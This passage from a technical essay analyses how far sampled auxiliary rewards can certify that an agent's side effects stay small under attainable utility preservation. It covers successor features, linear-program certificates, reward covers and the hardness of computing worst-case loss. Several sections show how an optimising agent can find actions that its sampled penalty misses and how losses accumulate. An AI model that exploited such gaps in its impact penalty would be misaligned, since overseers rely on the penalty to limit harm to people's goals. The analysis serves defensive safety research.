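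Another solution is to finish training and then test the policy on new samples. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, do this for neural controllers that balance a pole on a cart or fly a quadrotor. Each sample is a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. If the controller passes every test, they conclude with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios would make it break a safety limit or fall short of a stated level of performance. By the formula above, 459 tests without a failure are enough. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for small neural controllers, and *From Global to Local* (2026) uses a scenario bound to verify learned reachability.

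The robot experiments also show how a good average can hide safety failures. Curcio and colleagues compared their controllers with four standard reinforcement-learning agents, which converged to similar average returns. In the smaller of two test regions, those agents still broke the safety limits in 2.5% to 48% of scenarios, depending on the agent and the task.

### Why protection for all rewards does not follow

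Suppose the agent in the earlier example can settle permanently in any one of 100 outcomes. P gives each outcome an independent, uniformly random reward between 0 and 1. One action destroys outcome c.

A reward loses value only if c was its best outcome, which by symmetry holds for 1% of rewards. The probability that thirty draws all miss this 1% is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, and when they do, the AUP penalty for destroying c is exactly zero. The expected maximum of n independent uniform numbers is n/(n + 1), so destroying c lowers the average maximum by only 100/101 − 99/100 = 1/10,100. But the reward that is 1 in c and 0 everywhere else loses 1, the most any reward can lose.

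The bounds from the sample are all correct here, but they don't limit the worst loss. Thirty draws with no loss give an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of rewards that lose anything, and the true share is 1%.

A much larger sample would not help in practice. The loss under a random reward exceeds t only if the reward assigns c a value more than t above that of each of the other 99 outcomes, which has probability (1 − t)¹⁰⁰/100. With a million random rewards, designers would see about ten thousand losses, the largest probably around 0.09. They would need about 10³² rewards to expect one loss above 0.5.

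Large losses are so rare because the best of a hundred random numbers is usually only slightly higher than the second best, by about 0.01 on average. Almost every random reward therefore has a close substitute for its best outcome. Human goals often lack one, since someone who wants a particular vase to survive may have no use for the other 99 outcomes. Uniform sampling is astronomically unlikely to produce a goal like that.

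Other ways of drawing rewards give very different pictures of the same action:

| How P draws a reward | Share that lose anything | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform number for each outcome | 1% | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1 for one random outcome, 0 for the rest | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0 or 1 for each outcome, by coin toss | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 10⁻³⁰ | 1 |

When coin tosses decide whether each outcome is worth 0 or 1, a reward loses value only if c is the only outcome worth 1. The average loss therefore depends heavily on P, even though the action and its worst loss are the same in every row.

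Calafiore and Campi point out that P determines both which samples engineers draw and how they measure the quality of the result. P can be the real probability of each case or a measure of how much each case matters. Engineers can estimate how often a gust of a given strength will hit a quadrotor, but nobody has a comparable estimate for the goals people will later give an agent. Drawing each state's reward from a uniform distribution is a choice of convenience. A guarantee that at most 1% of rewards lose more than ε is therefore reassuring only to someone who thinks P puts reasonable weight on the goals that matter.

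Their paper also gives an extreme example in which a design that works in every case costs 1,000,000, while one that may fail in slightly more than one case in a million costs 0. This difference gives an engineer with a tight budget a reason to tolerate rare failures. An agent under pressure to earn task reward has the same incentive to give up the rare cases, which is a problem for an impact guarantee because the true objective may be one of them.

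To extend a guarantee from most rewards to all rewards, designers must rule out a large loss that affects only a tiny share of them. *Worst‐Case Violation of Sampled Convex Programs for Optimization with Uncertainty* derives an upper bound on the worst violation for sampled convex problems. With attainable utility, if two rewards differ by at most η in every state, their losses differ by at most 2η, so a reward that loses 1 has neighbours that lose at least 0.5. But with a hundred outcomes, only about one in 10³² rewards in the class loses more than 0.5, and random sampling won't find them. Designers can make better use of this 2η bound by deliberately choosing rewards that cover the class.

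### The agent optimises against the same sample

So far, the action was chosen before the auxiliary rewards were sampled, but an AUP agent chooses its actions afterward, under a penalty computed from those rewards.

Suppose the agent can choose among 1,000 actions, each of which harms 10% of rewards. For any given action, the probability that 30 randomly drawn rewards include none that it harms is 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2%. On average, 42 of the 1,000 actions therefore incur no penalty, and the agent will favour one of them if it is useful for the task. The action it picks harms 10% of rewards, which exceeds the 9.5% limit, even though the sample was ordinary.

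The standard remedy is the union bound. The probability that at least one of M statements is false is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. To have 95% confidence in all M statements, designers replace δ with δ/M in the formulas above. Here each statement compares one action in one state with doing nothing in that state. Attainable utility doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, so all the comparisons are fixed before the rewards are sampled, and the bound holds whichever actions the agent then chooses.

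The Correction gridworld has about 19 states and four actions besides doing nothing, which makes 76 comparisons. A world like SafeLife, with billions of states, might have ten billion comparisons.

| Comparisons M | Margin on the average loss, 30 rewards | Limit on the harmed share, 30 rewards | Rewards needed for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 9.5% | 299 |
| 76 | 0.37 | 22% | 729 |
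| 10 billion | 0.67 | 58% | 2,590 |

The number of rewards needed grows only with the logarithm of M, so ten billion comparisons require less than nine times as many rewards as a single comparison. That is surprisingly few, though still far more than the experiments used. The SafeLife agent used a million steps for its one auxiliary reward. At that rate, 2,590 rewards would take 2.6 billion steps, unless the agent could reuse its experience from one reward to the next.

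The union bound is also pessimistic when many comparisons involve the same damage. An agent may be able to break one vase from several positions, and each way harms the same rewards. Designers who knew about such overlaps could count fewer comparisons.

### Small losses add up

Even a bound that holds for every state and action covers only one step at a time. AUP's stepwise baseline already includes the damage from earlier actions. Turner and colleagues chose this baseline partly so that the agent would not be penalized repeatedly for a single past effect. But many small losses can then add up to a large one that does not show up in any single comparison.

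Suppose that the agent destroys 50 of the 100 outcomes one by one. When n outcomes are left, the average loss from destroying another is 1/(n(n + 1)), which is about 0.0001 for the first and 0.0004 for the fiftieth. The average total loss is still small, at 100/101 − 50/51, or about 0.0097, even though half of all rewards have lost their best outcome by then. For the reward that is 1 in the fifty destroyed outcomes and 0 in the others, the most the agent can obtain has fallen from 1 to 0.

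A class-wide bound on each step would not prevent this either. Take a reward that assigns 1.00, 0.98, 0.96 and so on down to 0.02 to fifty outcomes, and 0 to the other fifty. If the agent destroys the fifty valuable outcomes in that order, the loss under this reward is exactly 0.02 per step and 1 in total. In general, if the loss under a reward is at most ε per step, it can reach Tε over T steps. A bound on the share of harmed rewards weakens in the same way, because each step may harm different ones. If at most a share q of rewards have a loss above ε at each step, up to a share Tq can have a loss above Tε over T steps.

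AUP provides some protection against accumulation because it penalizes the agent at every step, and the sum of these penalties limits the total loss for the sampled rewards. But the auxiliary set stays the same, so whatever it misses at the first step it also misses later. In the example, thirty sampled rewards have at most thirty different best outcomes. The agent can destroy seventy others, one at a time, without a penalty at any step. A new random reward then has a 70% chance of having lost its best outcome, although none of the thirty sampled rewards has lost anything.

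This doesn't contradict the 9.5% limit, because the agent chose which outcomes to destroy after the draw. To cover the agent's whole plan, the union bound has to count all of the roughly 2¹⁰⁰ sets of outcomes that the agent could leave intact. Thirty clean rewards then show only that at most 91% of rewards lose anything. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 7,195 clean rewards.

### Auditing a finished policy with fresh rewards

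Designers can avoid the union bound by training the agent with one set of rewards and testing the finished policy with another set, drawn after training ends. The policy can't have adapted to the new rewards, so the simple formulas apply again. If 299 fresh rewards all lose at most ε, designers can be 95% confident that at most 1% of rewards lose more than ε. This test would quickly expose the agent that destroyed seventy outcomes, because there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of five fresh rewards would have lost value.

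The audit should compare the state the agent finally reaches with the state that would have resulted if it had never acted, because this comparison includes everything that accumulated along the way. This baseline gives the agent no reason to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, as long as nobody trains the agent on the audit's results.

An audit can still pass with one harmed reward if designers decide beforehand to tolerate one. They then need 473 fresh rewards instead of 299 for the same conclusion.

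Calafiore and Campi recommend a similar check on the solution of a sampled problem, and they note that a large test sample is easy to use because the check involves no optimisation. In AUP, however, computing the loss for a fresh reward is itself an optimisation problem, because auditors must find the best an agent could do for that reward from two different states. In SafeLife, this would mean training another network for each fresh reward.

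Sampled rewards also stop being fresh once designers use the results to improve the policy. When a controller fails in the robot study, Curcio and colleagues add the failed scenarios to the training set, retrain, and restart verification from the beginning, so the guarantee applies only to the final policy. Restarting alone does not account for repeated attempts. If each of ten unsafe policies has a 5% chance of passing its own audit, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Designers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each attempt, for example by replacing δ with δ/(k(k + 1)) at attempt k. These values add up to at most δ however many attempts there are. For a limit of 1%, the first audit then requires 368 clean rewards and the tenth requires 766.

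Even a properly run audit can miss a loss that matters. Suppose the agent has destroyed only outcome c, and auditors test 299 fresh uniform rewards for losses above 0.1. The policy will pass with probability above 99.99%, even though the agent can no longer earn anything under the reward that is 1 in c and 0 elsewhere.

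## What a finite set of solved rewards implies for linear combinations

Random sampling does not bound the worst loss without assumptions about how the rewards are related. Designers can prove much more if every reward in the class is linear, meaning a weighted sum of known state features. If the agent always followed one fixed policy, measuring the loss for a few of these rewards would determine it for all of them. Attainable utility is harder to determine because the best policy changes with the weights.

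### Successor features

Suppose that the designers of a factory record three features of each state, each between 0 and 1: how many chairs the factory is making, how many tables it is making, and how much energy it is saving. One customer's reward might be 0.5 × chairs + 0.3 × tables + 0.2 × energy. In general, if φ(s) is the list of d feature values in state s and w is a list of d weights, a linear reward is

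R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed tools for agents that face many rewards of this form in the same environment. In one of their examples, the weights are the prices of a producer's goods, which vary while the production line stays much the same.

The linear form can represent every reward that depends only on the state if the features are the state indicators that relative reachability uses. But d is then the number of states, so guarantees that depend on d become weak or require a lot of computation.

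The successor features of a policy π from state s are the expected discounted sum of the features that the policy will meet:

ψ(π, s) = expected value of φ(now) + γ · φ(one step later) + γ² · φ(two steps later) + …

The weights don't appear in this formula, so an agent can learn ψ(π, s) once and then compute the policy's value under any linear reward as w · ψ(π, s), which takes d multiplications. Ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms can learn ψ by treating each feature as the reward.

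Write v(R, s) for (1 − γ) · V(R, s), so that the loss for R is v(R, s₀) − v(R, s₁). Write v(π, R, s) for the same quantity when the agent follows a particular policy π instead of the best one. For a fixed policy, the change from s₀ to s₁ is

v(π, R, s₀) − v(π, R, s₁) = (1 − γ) · w · (ψ(π, s₀) − ψ(π, s₁)),

which is linear in w. Suppose that spilled paint costs the policy 0.10 on chairs, 0.02 on tables and nothing on energy. Three tests, one for each feature, reveal these numbers, and the customer's loss then has to be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.056. In the same way, d tests settle a class with d features, provided that no test reward is a weighted sum of the others.

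The tested weight vectors should also point in clearly different directions. If designers test (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), they can calculate the loss for (0, 1) as ten times the difference between the two results. But an error of 0.01 in each result can become an error of 0.2 in that calculated loss.

### Attainable utility is only convex in the weights

Attainable utility is the value of the best policy, so

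v(R, s) = the maximum over all policies π of (1 − γ) · w · ψ(π, s).

As the weights vary, the value of each policy traces a straight line, or a flat surface if there are several weights. The maximum of many straight lines is convex, meaning that it can bend upward but never downward. For a mixture of two rewards with shares m and 1 − m, convexity gives

v(m·R₁ + (1 − m)·R₂, s) ≤ m · v(R₁, s) + (1 − m) · v(R₂, s).

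The right-hand side lets the agent use a different policy for each reward, while the left-hand side makes it serve both with one policy.

The loss is the difference between two convex functions, and such a difference can bend either way. It can be zero at both ends of a line of rewards and large in the middle. Take the earlier example, in which an agent can settle permanently in outcome a, b or c and one action destroys c. List each reward's values for a, b and c in that order, and let

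r₁ = (1, 0, 0.9) and r₂ = (0, 1, 0.9).

Destroying c does not lower the attainable value of either reward, since the best outcome for r₁ is a and the best for r₂ is b. But the average of the two rewards assigns 0.5 to a, 0.5 to b and 0.9 to c, so its attainable value falls from 0.9 to 0.5. If the agent's policy were fixed, checking r₁ and r₂ would be enough to determine the effect on every mixture of them, but here those checks miss a loss of 0.4.

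Outcome c is a good compromise between two goals but the best outcome for neither. If a is a workshop that makes only chairs, b one that makes only tables, and c one that makes both almost as well, then c matters most to someone who wants both. Auxiliary rewards that each describe only one goal will tend to miss the loss of such compromises.

Adding auxiliary rewards doesn't necessarily help. Suppose thirty customers each have a private outcome worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and one shared outcome is worth 0.99 to all of them. If the shared outcome is destroyed, each customer's attainable value stays at 1, so the AUP penalty over their rewards is zero. But the attainable value of their average reward falls from 0.99 to 1/30.

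Testing each feature separately can fail too. Suppose tracks connect every pair of three stations, x, y and z, and a robot must move along a track at every step. The features record which station it is at. The robot stands at z and destroys the track between x and y. It can still visit any single station every other step, as before, so it loses nothing under any of the three single-station rewards. But under a reward of 1 at both x and y, the robot could previously collect reward at almost every step by shuttling between them. Now it can collect reward only every other step, so it loses about 0.5 per step on average.

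### A certificate from linear programming

Convexity still gives an upper bound on what the agent could have achieved before the action. Suppose that designers have solved N rewards, R₁ to R_N, which means that they have computed the attainable utility of each from both states. Let R_α be a mixture with shares α₁ to α_N, which are non-negative and sum to 1. Then

v(R_α, s₀) ≤ Σᵢ αᵢ · v(Rᵢ, s₀).

After the action, any policy that the designers know gives a lower bound, because the best policy for the mixture does at least as well. The best policies for the solved rewards are already known, and their successor features give their values under every mixture. If these policies are π₁ to π_N,

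v(R_α, s₁) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ · v(πⱼ, Rᵢ, s₁) for every j.

Subtracting the best lower bound from the upper bound gives a limit on the loss for one mixture. To cover all mixtures at once, designers choose the shares αᵢ and a number t that

maximise Σᵢ αᵢ · v(Rᵢ, s₀) − t

subject to t ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ · v(πⱼ, Rᵢ, s₁) for every j, with αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

This problem is a linear program, meaning its objective and constraints are all linear, and standard software can solve such problems with thousands of unknowns. The solution gives a bound that holds for all mixtures of the solved rewards.

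In the example, both solved values before the action are 1, so the upper bound is 1 for every mixture. After the action, settling in a is worth m and settling in b is worth 1 − m.

| Share m of r₁ | True value before | True value after | True loss | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

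The program returns 0.5, which is safe but slightly pessimistic. It is 0.1 too high because the upper bound is calculated as if the agent could get the maximum of both rewards at once, and no outcome gives both maximums.

Designers can tighten the certificate by solving another reward. If they solve the average of r₁ and r₂, they learn that its value before the action is 0.9, not 1. They can then run one program for mixtures of r₁ with the average and another for mixtures of the average with r₂. Both return 0.4, the true worst loss. A single program over all three rewards would still return 0.5, because it could represent the average as half r₁ and half r₂ without using its solved value.

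If N rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each has zero loss, the certificate is at most 1 − 1/N. The upper bound is a sum of N terms, αᵢ · v(Rᵢ, s₀). After the action, the policy for the reward with the largest term still achieves at least that term's value, which is at least 1/N of the sum. The limit is 0.5 for N = 2 and about 0.97 for N = 30. The example with thirty customers comes within 0.01 of this limit, so zero loss on thirty rewards proves very little about their mixtures.

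The certificate is much stronger when one policy is best for all the solved rewards after the action. That policy secures Σᵢ αᵢ · v(Rᵢ, s₁) for the mixture, and therefore

L(R_α) ≤ Σᵢ αᵢ · L(Rᵢ).

A mixture of solved rewards can lose more than ε even if each solved reward loses at most ε. This happened with r₁ and r₂ because, once c is gone, the agent needs a for one reward and b for the other. Rewards with similar weights often share a best policy, so designers gain more from splitting the class into groups of similar rewards than from putting every test into one large program.

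### Bounds from research on transfer

The upper and lower bounds in this certificate come from research on transfer, the reuse of what an agent learned for one reward when it gets another. That research is meant to save training time, not to limit side effects, and it concerns values from a single state. Applying the bounds to a loss means using one before the action and the other after it.

Barreto and colleagues reuse old policies through generalised policy improvement (GPI). In each state, the agent considers every first action followed by each known policy, and takes the first action with the highest value under the new reward. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every known policy, and it can be better than all of them. Suppose that c has not yet been destroyed and that the agent knows only how to settle in a and how to settle in b. Each of these policies is worth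 0.5 under the average reward. With GPI, the agent also considers moving to c first, and once there it stays, whichever policy it then follows. It therefore achieves the best value, 0.9.

Their second theorem limits how far GPI can fall short of the best policy for a new reward with weights w. With exact values, and with the same factor of 1 − γ as in the losses,

shortfall ≤ 2 · φ_max · (distance from w to the nearest solved weights),

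where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature list in any state. This makes precise the idea that an agent should do well on a task similar to one it has solved. But the bound is often loose. In the example φ_max is 1, and the average reward lies about 0.71 from both r₁ and r₂, so the theorem allows a shortfall of 1.41. The true shortfall is zero, and no policy could fall short by more than 0.9.

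*Policy Caches with Successor Features* (Nemecek and Parr, 2021) uses the solved values as well as the distances. The upper bound is the weighted sum of solved values, and the lower bound is the value of the best stored policy. The bounds also hold when the non-negative weights don't add up to 1. If a new reward can be written as a mixture in several ways, a linear program finds the mixture with the lowest upper bound. For the average of r₁ and r₂, the theorem puts the value before the action between 0.5 and 1. The paper's algorithm also considers every first action, as GPI does, which raises the lower bound to 0.9.

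Nemecek and Parr tested the method in a gridworld with twelve objects. Each of twelve base rewards gave 2 for one of the objects and 1 for reaching the goal, and the agent was then given 1,573 equal mixtures of two to five base rewards. It learned a new policy only if the upper bound exceeded the lower by more than 10%, which let it skip learning about two thirds of the time. The bound from Barreto and colleagues was looser by much more than the gap between Nemecek and Parr's own two bounds. Even so, a tolerance of 10% in a small room required solving roughly 500 rewards.

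In another test, with a simulated robot arm, the stored policies were already close to the best possible for most new rewards. But the upper bounds stayed well above what those policies achieved until the agent had solved many more rewards. This kind of error doesn't make an impact guarantee unsafe, but designers may reject a safe action because the certificate shows a possible loss where there is little or none.

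Errors in learned values are more dangerous. If each learned value may be off by up to e, the GPI guarantee weakens by 2e/(1 − γ), in the original units of discounted reward. With γ = 0.996 this is 500e, so an error of 0.5 on values that can reach 250 leaves no guarantee. Nemecek and Parr's bounds add the errors of the solved values without the factor of 1/(1 − γ). But designers have to know those errors, and in the experiments these were assumed to be small. A certificate computed from neural networks with unknown errors is therefore only an estimate.

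All of these results also assume that the transition function is correct. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends Barreto and colleagues' bound to tasks that differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards. It adds terms that grow with the mismatch between the two sets of dynamics and vanish when they agree. Designers who solve for values in a simulator need to make a similar allowance before using those values to certify anything about a real factory.

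### Rewards with negative shares

Mixtures, which use only non-negative coefficients, leave out many linear rewards. With two solved rewards, mixtures cover only the wedge between the two weight vectors, rather than the whole plane that arbitrary coefficients would cover. If someone wants to avoid what an auxiliary reward favours, their reward gives that auxiliary reward a negative coefficient.

Convexity gives no upper bound when a share is negative, because a reward's solved value doesn't limit how low its value can go under other policies. *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2022) therefore adds a floor for each reward, a number that no policy's value can fall below. The upper bound multiplies each positive share by that reward's solved value and each negative share by that reward's floor, then adds the results. The value of receiving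 the lowest possible reward at every step is always a valid floor.

This works well for r₁ − 0.5 · r₂, which is (1, −0.5, 0.45). The floor for r₂ is 0, so the upper bound is 1, and the agent achieves it by settling in a. It works badly for −r₁ − r₂, which is (−1, −1, −1.8). Both floors are 0, so the upper bound before the action is 0, but the best the agent can do is −1. It can avoid r₁ by settling in b or avoid r₂ by settling in a, but it can't do both. Destroying c removes only the worst outcome and does not lower the best attainable value, yet the certificate allows a loss of 1.

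### Choosing which reward to solve next

Designers can choose auxiliary rewards systematically instead of at random. In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) choose each new reward where the known policies might fall furthest short of the best. As the weights of the linear combination vary, the value of the best known policy forms a surface of flat pieces. Cheng had already proved that the largest possible shortfall occurs at one of the corners where these pieces meet, so the algorithm needs to examine only the corners.

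In the example, before the action, solving r₁ and r₂ yields the policies "settle in a" and "settle in b", and the better of the two is worth the larger of m and 1 − m. This V-shaped curve has its corner at m = 0.5, which is the average of the two rewards. Solving that average finds outcome c, worth 0.9, and moves the corners to m = 0.1 and m = 0.9. Solving the rewards at those corners yields no improvement, so the search is complete, and the five solved rewards give the exact attainable value of every mixture. After c is destroyed, three solved rewards are enough, because solving the average yields no new policy.

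A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains an optimal policy for every linear reward. In a finite environment a finite set always suffices, so a finite number of tests can in principle cover an infinite class of rewards. The choice of which rewards to solve matters. In a robot-arm experiment with four targets, Alegre and colleagues' algorithm found a sufficient set of policies after five rounds. A method that solved randomly chosen rewards still performed slightly worse after about three times as many rounds. The comparison used the average return over test rewards, so it doesn't measure worst-case performance.

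The difficulty is that a convex coverage set often contains many policies, as Alegre and colleagues note, and the number of corners can grow quickly with the number of features. For an impact guarantee, designers would also need one set for each of the two states they compare.

### Covering the whole class

Designers can avoid analyzing the geometry of policies by testing enough rewards that every reward in the class is close to a tested one. This works because similar rewards have similar losses, by the 2η bound mentioned earlier.

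Take two rewards, R and R′, that differ by at most η in every state. Under any policy, their discounted totals differ by at most η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ). So the policy that is best for R′ earns at least V(R′, s) − η/(1 − γ) under R, and the best policy for R earns at least as much. The same argument works with R and R′ exchanged. After multiplication by 1 − γ,

|v(R, s) − v(R′, s)| ≤ η.

Barreto and colleagues prove this inequality, without the rescaling, on the way to their second theorem. The loss is the difference between two such values, one from s₀ and one from s₁, and each can shift by at most η. Hence

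|L(R) − L(R′)| ≤ 2η.

The factor of 2 is necessary. In the three-outcome example, destroying c causes no loss under the reward (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Changing each value by 0.1 to get (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) raises the loss to 0.2.

A finite set of rewards is a cover with spacing η if every reward in the class differs from some member of the set by at most η in every state. If an action causes a loss of at most ε for every reward in the cover, it causes a loss of at most ε + 2η for every reward in the class. This bound is deterministic and holds for any action, including one the agent found by searching for gaps in its penalty. Barreto and colleagues suggest using covers in a similar way, to build a library of policies good enough for any task in an infinite set.

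The drawback is the number of rewards that must be solved. Suppose the class contains all weight vectors of length at most 1, and each state's feature vector also has length at most 1. Then two rewards differ in any state by at most the distance between their weight vectors, so it is enough to cover a unit ball in d dimensions.

To build a cover, designers can pick points in the ball one at a time, each more than η from all earlier ones, until no further point fits. Every point in the ball is then within η of a chosen one, since otherwise it would still fit. To count the chosen points, draw a small ball of radius η/2 around each. The small balls don't overlap, and they all lie inside a ball of radius 1 + η/2. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the number of points is at most

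((1 + η/2) / (η/2))^d = (1 + 2/η)^d.

With η = 0.1, this is 21^d.

| Features d | Rewards sufficient for η = 0.1 | Rewards necessary for η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21³ = 9,261 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 21¹⁰ ≈ 17 trillion | 10 billion |

The last column gives a lower bound. Each chosen point covers a ball of radius 0.1, which has 1/10^d of the volume of the unit ball, so covering the weights this finely takes at least 10^d points, however they are arranged.

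In return, designers get a bound of ε + 0.2. Rewards in this class range from −1 to 1, so a loss can be as large as 2, and the 0.2 allowance is a tenth of that. Halving the allowance multiplies the number of rewards to solve by about eight in three dimensions and about a thousand in ten.

Scaling a reward by a positive number scales its loss by the same number, so designers need to cover only weight lists of length 1. The small balls then all lie in a shell between radii 0.95 and 1.05, and the count falls to 21^d − 19^d. In three dimensions this is 2,402 instead of 9,261. In ten dimensions it is still more than ten trillion, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface.

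With three features, a cover is therefore feasible wherever designers can solve a few thousand rewards. That is about eight times the 299 random rewards that certify 99% of a class, but the cover's guarantee applies to every reward in the class. An AUP penalty over the cover would have to use the largest loss, because the average can be small even when one loss is large.

Covers are wasteful because they treat every region of the class alike. Parr (1998), in *Flexible Decomposition Algorithms for Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Problems*, faced the same problem when storing policies for one part of a larger decision problem, where the best policy for that part depends on the values of states elsewhere. The simplest method solves a grid of cases and bounds the loss from using the policy of the nearest grid point. Parr's algorithm instead uses convexity to look for a case in which the stored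 policies may fall short by more than ε, adds a policy for that case, and stops when none remains. Convexity can also reduce the number of tests an impact certificate needs. If one policy stays best after the action throughout a region of weights, testing the corners is enough, however large the region is. Designers who know all the policies that matter can compute the exact worst loss over the linear rewards. For Lipschitz rewards, which have no fixed list of weights, a cover can be far larger still.

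## Computing the worst loss over all linear rewards

The linear-program certificate gives only an upper bound on the worst loss. When rewards are linear in known features, the worst loss exactly equals a distance between two convex sets. These sets describe everything the agent could bring about before the action and everything it can still bring about afterwards.

### The attainable feature set

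Here x(π, s) denotes the successor features of a policy π multiplied by 1 − γ. It is a weighted average of the features the policy will encounter, with later steps counting for less. In the factory, x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) means that this average is 0.6 for chair-making, 0.2 for table-making and 0.5 for energy saving.

The attainable feature set K(s) contains x(π, s) for every policy π the agent could follow from s. The set is convex because the agent can choose randomly between two policies at the start, which gives expected features on the line segment between those of the two policies. In a finite MDP the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and each corner comes from a deterministic policy.

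A policy is worth w · x under the reward with weights w, so the rescaled attainable utility is

v(R, s) = h(K(s), w), where h(K, w) = the maximum of w · x over all x in K.

The function h is the support function of K. When w has length 1, h(w) measures how far K extends in the direction of w, so solving one auxiliary reward measures K in a single direction.

This explains why testing r₁ = (1, 0, 0.9) and r₂ = (0, 1, 0.9) did not detect the loss of outcome c. With the values under r₁ and r₂ as the two features, a is at (1, 0), b at (0, 1) and c at (0.9, 0.9). Before the action, the attainable set is the triangle with these corners. Destroying c leaves only the edge from a to b. The triangle extends no further right or up than that edge, so the best attainable value under each tested reward stays the same. The triangle does extend further along the diagonal, so destroying c lowers the best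 attainable value under the average of r₁ and r₂.

### The worst loss is a distance

Write K₀ for the attainable feature set from the baseline state s₀ and K₁ for the one from s₁. The loss is

L(w) = h(K₀, w) − h(K₁, w).

Let the reward class contain all weight vectors of length at most 1. Then the worst loss is the greatest distance from a point in K₀ to the set K₁:

max L(w) over |w| ≤ 1 = max over x in K₀ of (min over y in K₁ of |x − y|).

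This quantity is the directed Hausdorff distance from K₀ to K₁. To derive the identity, we fix a point x the agent could attain before the action. Under weights w, the agent's best remaining option falls short of x by the minimum of w · (x − y) over y in K₁. The worst weights for x maximise this minimum. The set of weights and K₁ are both convex, and the expression is linear in w and in y, so we can swap the maximum and minimum by the minimax theorem. For a fixed y, the largest value of w · (x − y) is |x − y|, which occurs when w points from y towards x. The worst shortfall for x is therefore its distance to the nearest y in K₁, and the worst loss is the largest such distance over all x in K₀.

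*Computational Aspects of the Hausdorff Distance in Unbounded Dimension* (König, 2014) proves the two-sided version, in which the largest absolute difference between two support functions equals the ordinary Hausdorff distance, the larger of the two directed distances. This version suits AUP, which penalises gains as well as losses.

In the three-outcome example, give each outcome its own indicator feature. K₀ is then the triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and destroying c leaves the edge between the first two. The point of the triangle farthest from this edge is (0, 0, 1), and the nearest point on the edge is (½, ½, 0). The worst loss is

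√(¼ + ¼ + 1) = √1.5 ≈ 1.22,

and the worst weights point from the edge to the corner, in proportion to (−½, −½, 1).

The worst loss in this example was 1 when rewards lay between 0 and 1. It is higher here only because this class measures a reward's size by the length of its weight vector. The three indicators always add up to 1, so adding the same number to every weight adds a constant to the reward and leaves the loss unchanged. Adding ½ to each of the worst weights gives (0, 0, 1.5), so they represent the same preferences as the reward that is 1 in c and 0 elsewhere. Scaled to length 1, the worst weights give rewards from −0.41 to 0.82, and an agent that destroys c loses the whole span of 1.22.

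The identity also holds for other convex classes of weights if we replace |x − y| with the largest value of w · (x − y) over the class. For Lipschitz rewards, this gives the Wasserstein distance.

### Where the computation becomes hard

The distance from x to K₁ is a convex function of x, so its maximum over K₀ occurs at a corner. If designers have a list of the corners of K₀, they can find the point of K₁ nearest to each one.

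They don't need a list of the corners of K₁ for this. A policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted share of time that it spends in state s taking action a. The possible occupancy measures from s₁ are exactly the non-negative numbers that satisfy, for every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) · [s′ = s₁] + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · μ(s, a),

where the last sum runs over all states s and actions a, P is the transition function, and [s′ = s₁] is 1 if s′ is s₁ and 0 otherwise. The equation says that all time spent in s′ comes either from starting there or from arriving there. The policy's average features are y = Σ μ(s, a) · φ(s). Minimising |x − y|² under these linear conditions is a convex problem with one unknown for each pair of a state and an action, and standard software can solve it.

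Listing the corners of K₀ is harder. Suppose a robot walks through 30 rooms and leaves each by one of two doors. Feature i records whether it used the left door in room i. Each combination of doors gives a different corner, so K₀ has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion, even though the environment has fewer than a hundred states.

König shows that this matters for polytopes in general. The Hausdorff distance between two polytopes can be computed in polynomial time if both are given as lists of corners. If at least one is given as a list of flat faces instead, the problem is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have none known. The problem is also W[1]-hard in the dimension. Roughly, unless a standard conjecture fails, no algorithm can have a running time that is a fixed power of the input size multiplied by a factor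 that depends only on the dimension. For the usual Euclidean distance, König's argument takes the second polytope to be a single point at the origin. Computing the distance then means finding the longest vector in the first polytope, which is already hard. In terms of impact, the set of options before the action makes the problem hard, even if the action leaves only one option.

Attainable feature sets are a special kind of polytope, but a reduction from the maximum-cut problem shows that they are no easier. That problem, which is NP-hard, is to divide the n nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The reduction uses an MDP in which the agent visits the nodes in order and assigns each to a group, with one feature per link. Assigning the first node of a link to group 1 contributes +1 to the link's feature, and assigning it to group 2 contributes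 −1. The signs are reversed for the second node, so the total is 0 if both nodes are in the same group and +2 or −2 if they are not. Scaling down the features of the earlier nodes cancels the effect of discounting.

Now suppose the action under test sends the agent straight to a dead end where every feature is 0. Then K₁ contains only the origin, so the worst loss is the length of the longest vector in K₀. This length is 2 · √(links cut) times a known constant. A fast method that always computed the worst loss exactly would therefore solve every maximum-cut problem.

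The reduction needs as many features as the network has links, so it doesn't rule out exact answers with only a few features. With three features and a moderate number of corners, solving one convex problem per corner is practical.

### Approximating the set before the action

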